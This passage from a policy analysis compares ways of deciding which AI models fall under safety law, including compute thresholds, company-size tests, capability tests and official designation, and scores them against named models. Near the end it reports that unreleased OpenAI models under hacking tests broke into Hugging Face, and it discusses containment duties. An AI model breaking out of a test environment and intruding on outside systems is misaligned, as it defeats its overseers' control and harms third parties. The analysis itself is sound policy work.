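Gemini Ultra, at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, would have set the threshold at 5 × 10^24 in 2024. Grok 4, the largest run Epoch AI knows of, would have raised it to about 5 × 10^25 in the second half of 2025. The threshold can't fall, because the record for the largest run can't fall, so a company that plans a run below the current threshold doesn't risk exceeding a later one.

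The median forecast for 2025 to 2028 is that 14 to 16 new models a year will use at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run, with 90 percent ranges from 6 to 35. A threshold at about a third of the largest run would catch 6 to 8 models a year, and one at about a thirtieth would catch 20 to 24. A regulator could plan its staffing around numbers like these, whereas the total number of models above a fixed threshold keeps growing.

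Only the median is steady, though. Kumar and Manning's data contain 7 models within tenfold of the largest run in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. Their method gave medians of 12, 9, 9 and 9 for those years, although all four real counts fell within its 90 percent ranges. For 2024, when the largest new run was no bigger than 2023's, the median is 31. A moving threshold seems to cover more models when the biggest runs stop growing and other developers catch up.

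The regulator would also need the compute totals of all the leading developers, which they keep secret. Because the threshold would be a tenth of the leader's total, publishing it would reveal that total.

But the more basic problem is that a model doesn't become safer when a rival trains a bigger one. If the leading models have reached 10^27, as David Sacks has said, the moving line is now at 10^26, the same as the US line, and the frontier Claude models that McCandlish described fall below it. One company could exempt most of its competitors by training one much larger model. Kumar and Manning acknowledge that the choice depends on whether danger comes from the amount of compute itself or from a model's position relative to the frontier. A moving line suits a government that wants early warning of new abilities, but it's a bad way to track abilities already known to be dangerous.

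### Rules that attach to the company

A pure company rule ignores compute and covers every model that a large AI developer builds. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, shows how many measures of size are available:

- a valuation above $10 billion, with AI a substantial part of the business;
- more than $1 billion raised for AI development;
- more than $500 million a year in AI research spending;
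- more than $500 million a year in revenue from AI products;
- more than 500 employees working on AI.

The initiative puts these next to a compute measure of 10^26, which a commission could adjust, and adds a separate requirement about frontier capability.

A trigger that doesn't depend on compute has advantages. A company that finds a way to train the same model with a tenth of the compute is still covered, so McCandlish's disclosure would not have affected whether the rule applied. Nobody has to settle how to count the compute used for synthetic data or a teacher model. The rule can also apply to a model that is still in training or that the company never intends to sell.

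*The California Report* nevertheless calls generic company thresholds usually undesirable, because companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI can look small by conventional measures like head count, while a huge firm in another industry that is only experimenting with AI can look large. Measuring AI revenue and AI spending, as the initiative does, mostly solves both problems. It doesn't solve a third, which the report illustrates with DeepSeek: a small organisation can build a very influential model.

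New entrants are the hardest case, partly because accounts record past results. Suppose a startup takes in $40 million in 2026 and $900 million in 2027. A rule based on the previous year's revenue, like SB 53's test for large developers, would not cover it until 2028, perhaps a year after it released the model behind that growth. A spending test would usually cover it sooner, but only if the model was expensive to build.

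Company thresholds also invite lobbying, since every company can tell which figure would exempt it. The California Assembly analysis of SB 53 lists the higher revenue threshold and the removal of independent audits, which would have started in 2030, among the changes made to address opponents' concerns.

### Testing what a model can do

US law limits lead in products for children 12 and under to 100 parts per million. *The California Report* uses this limit as its example of a trigger based on a property of the product. The equivalent for AI might be a model's score on a test of finding software flaws, which would measure the danger much more directly than a count of training operations does.

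Tests of dangerous abilities are much less settled than laboratory tests for lead. Developers applied high-risk safeguards to Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 as a precaution, without proof that the models were dangerous. A law that covered only models *shown* to be dangerous would have missed all three, while one that covered models whose developers couldn't rule out danger would have included them. The choice between those wordings affects which models are covered at least as much as a tenfold change in the compute threshold does.

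Tests can also understate ability. In the AI Security Institute's hacking exercises, models solved some tasks only after using more than 10 million tokens, so a tester who stopped there would have recorded failures. Most of the evidence comes from developers, who may have a reason to stop early. Moses says their internal risk reports consistently underestimate threats and leave out important information. Outside evaluators would help. California and dozens of countries want to require them to conduct audits, but lawmakers are still learning about the job and its pitfalls, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

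Even a perfect test requires at least a partly trained model, so the results come too late to decide who must protect a model from theft during training or tell the government about a planned run. Unless regulators want to test every model, they also have to choose which ones to test, probably by compute or company size.

Some capability rules still need another trigger. A House bill introduced on 25 June would require developers of frontier models to report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), but something else has to determine which models are "frontier".

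### Designating single models

The AI Act lets the European Commission apply the Act's systemic-risk rules to models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. According to *The California Report*'s summary of Annex XIII, the Commission can consider a model's parameters, training data, cost, energy use and test results, as well as how widely people use it. One threshold for use is 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can also alert the Commission to a model that falls below the numerical thresholds.

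Designation is the most flexible alternative because officials can respond to a surprising model without waiting for a new law, but it is also the least predictable for developers. Officials will usually hear of a small company's model only after its release, and if anyone can download the model, officials can't recall the copies. User counts are little help with downloadable models, since people who run a model on their own computers don't register with its developer.

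The nearest American example is the Commerce Department's use of export controls in June 2026 against what were almost certainly Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The department acted within three days of their launch, which is very fast for a government but still after release. These models were also very easy to notice, whereas one from a little-known laboratory might have gone unnoticed for months.

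### The triggers in the 2026 proposals

The proposals that the Governor of California announced in November use several triggers, none with a numerical threshold. Baseline standards would apply to "all AI companies", which is a company trigger with no minimum size. Independent oversight would apply to "powerful" models, which could refer to compute, capability or both. Emergency shutdown would apply to "dangerous" systems, a trigger that would work much like designation.

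Another proposal is a power to cap recursive self-improvement, which the announcement describes as a model designing its own successor without human input. The power would apply based on how developers use their models. Such self-improvement could happen inside one company, with a model the public never sees, so the state would probably learn of it only from the developer, its auditors or a whistleblower.

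The legislature still has to turn all this into law. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will work with it on the recommendations from January (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*). In the meantime, Newsom plans an executive order to let agencies start preparing (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*). If the bill literally covers "all AI companies", a two-person startup will have to meet the same baseline as OpenAI. Legislators seem more likely to add a threshold, and then they will face the same choice as in 2025. Ziosi and colleagues list which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape California's approach for years.

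In Congress, the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with tiers based on company size. One of its sponsors, Scott Franklin, said it focused on only a "handful of companies" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan outlined an updated version on 19 November. Hashim and colleagues report that the main changes are a federal floor for AI legislation and a new category of catastrophic risk for recursive self-improvement. Neither is a new trigger, since the first concerns federal and state powers and the second concerns the risks a covered developer has to consider. Progress has been slow, and by mid-September none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

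The US government's arrangement for testing models before release relies on capability. Executive Order 14409 calls for a classified benchmarking process to determine which systems count as covered frontier models. Secrecy makes it harder for a developer to train a model for the test, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the government has set a sensible threshold or applied it evenly. The California announcement criticises the federal approach as voluntary, and a developer with something to hide can stay out of a voluntary arrangement.

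### Four cases and six dangerous models

The table compares the triggers on four cases. Claude Mythos Preview represents a very large frontier model and Claude Opus 4.6 an efficient one below 10^26, though both placements depend on outside guesses. DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model that took little compute to train and is free for anyone to download. The OpenAI models behind the Hugging Face intrusion were unreleased and under test. The last column applies each trigger to the six dangerous models in the scorecard, which excludes the Hugging Face intrusion. As before, the comparison assumes each rule had applied throughout.

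| Trigger | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek-R1 | OpenAI's models under test | Dangerous models caught, of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US line, 10^26 | Probably | Probably not | No | Unclear | 0 to 5 |
| EU line, 10^25 | Yes | Yes | No | Very probably | 5 or 6 |
| 10^25 with a size test | Yes | Yes | No | Very probably | 5 or 6 |
| Within tenfold of the largest run | Yes | Yes, narrowly | No, narrowly | Unclear | 5 or 6, if the guesses are right |
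| Company revenue or spending | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes | 6 |
| Capability, danger shown | Yes | Unclear | No | Too late | 2 or 3 |
| Capability, danger not ruled out | Yes | Yes | Probably not | Too late | 6 |
| Official designation | Possible | Possible | Possible, after release | Probably not | 0 to 6 |

Another trigger could improve on the US threshold far more than on the EU threshold. The EU threshold already captures at least five of the six dangerous models. The only one it might miss is ChatGPT agent, whose training compute OpenAI hasn't disclosed.

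The moving threshold does well in the table partly by luck. Nesov's guess for Opus 4.6 is 7.5 × 10^25 operations, only 1.5 times the threshold at the time, and GPT-5 is about as close. Epoch AI's estimates from test scores are off by more than a factor of 1.5 on average. If Mythos Preview took 10^27 operations to train, a model trained with as much compute as Opus 4.6 but released a few months later would have fallen below the threshold.

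The broader capability test caught all six models, but that result is close to circular. Most of the six are on the list only because their developers switched on safeguards for them, and the developers did so largely because of capability tests.

A similar bias favours the company rule. All six models come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which were both spending billions of dollars a year by the time the first of them came out, so the list can't show how often the rule would miss a dangerous model from a small developer. The last column also leaves out how many harmless models the rule would cover. It covers at least 11 of the scorecard's 14 models, five of them harmless by the four indicators, and it would cover many minor models from the same companies that the scorecard omits. This matters less if the law requires one risk report per company than if it requires tests of every model.

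No trigger clearly catches DeepSeek-R1. It was about a quarter below the moving line, and DeepSeek doesn't publish the accounts needed to apply the company test. Missing R1 may have been right, since it met none of the indicators of danger. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is also downloadable, is more worrying because of its high hacking score, and its undisclosed compute could be on either side of the EU line. A capability test would have given regulators a reason to examine it before Moonshot published its parameters on 4 November. This is the best argument in the record for adding such a test to a compute line.

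A trigger based on the result of a hacking test would have come too late for the unreleased models, which broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was measuring their hacking skill. The EU probably couldn't have designated them either, unless they counted as versions of a model already on the market. A company rule would have covered OpenAI from the start, but that alone wouldn't have kept the models contained. In August, Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wants to add language on containing models to the FRONTIER Act because of this incident. A duty to contain models would have to begin before the first dangerous test, when only compute and the company's size are known.
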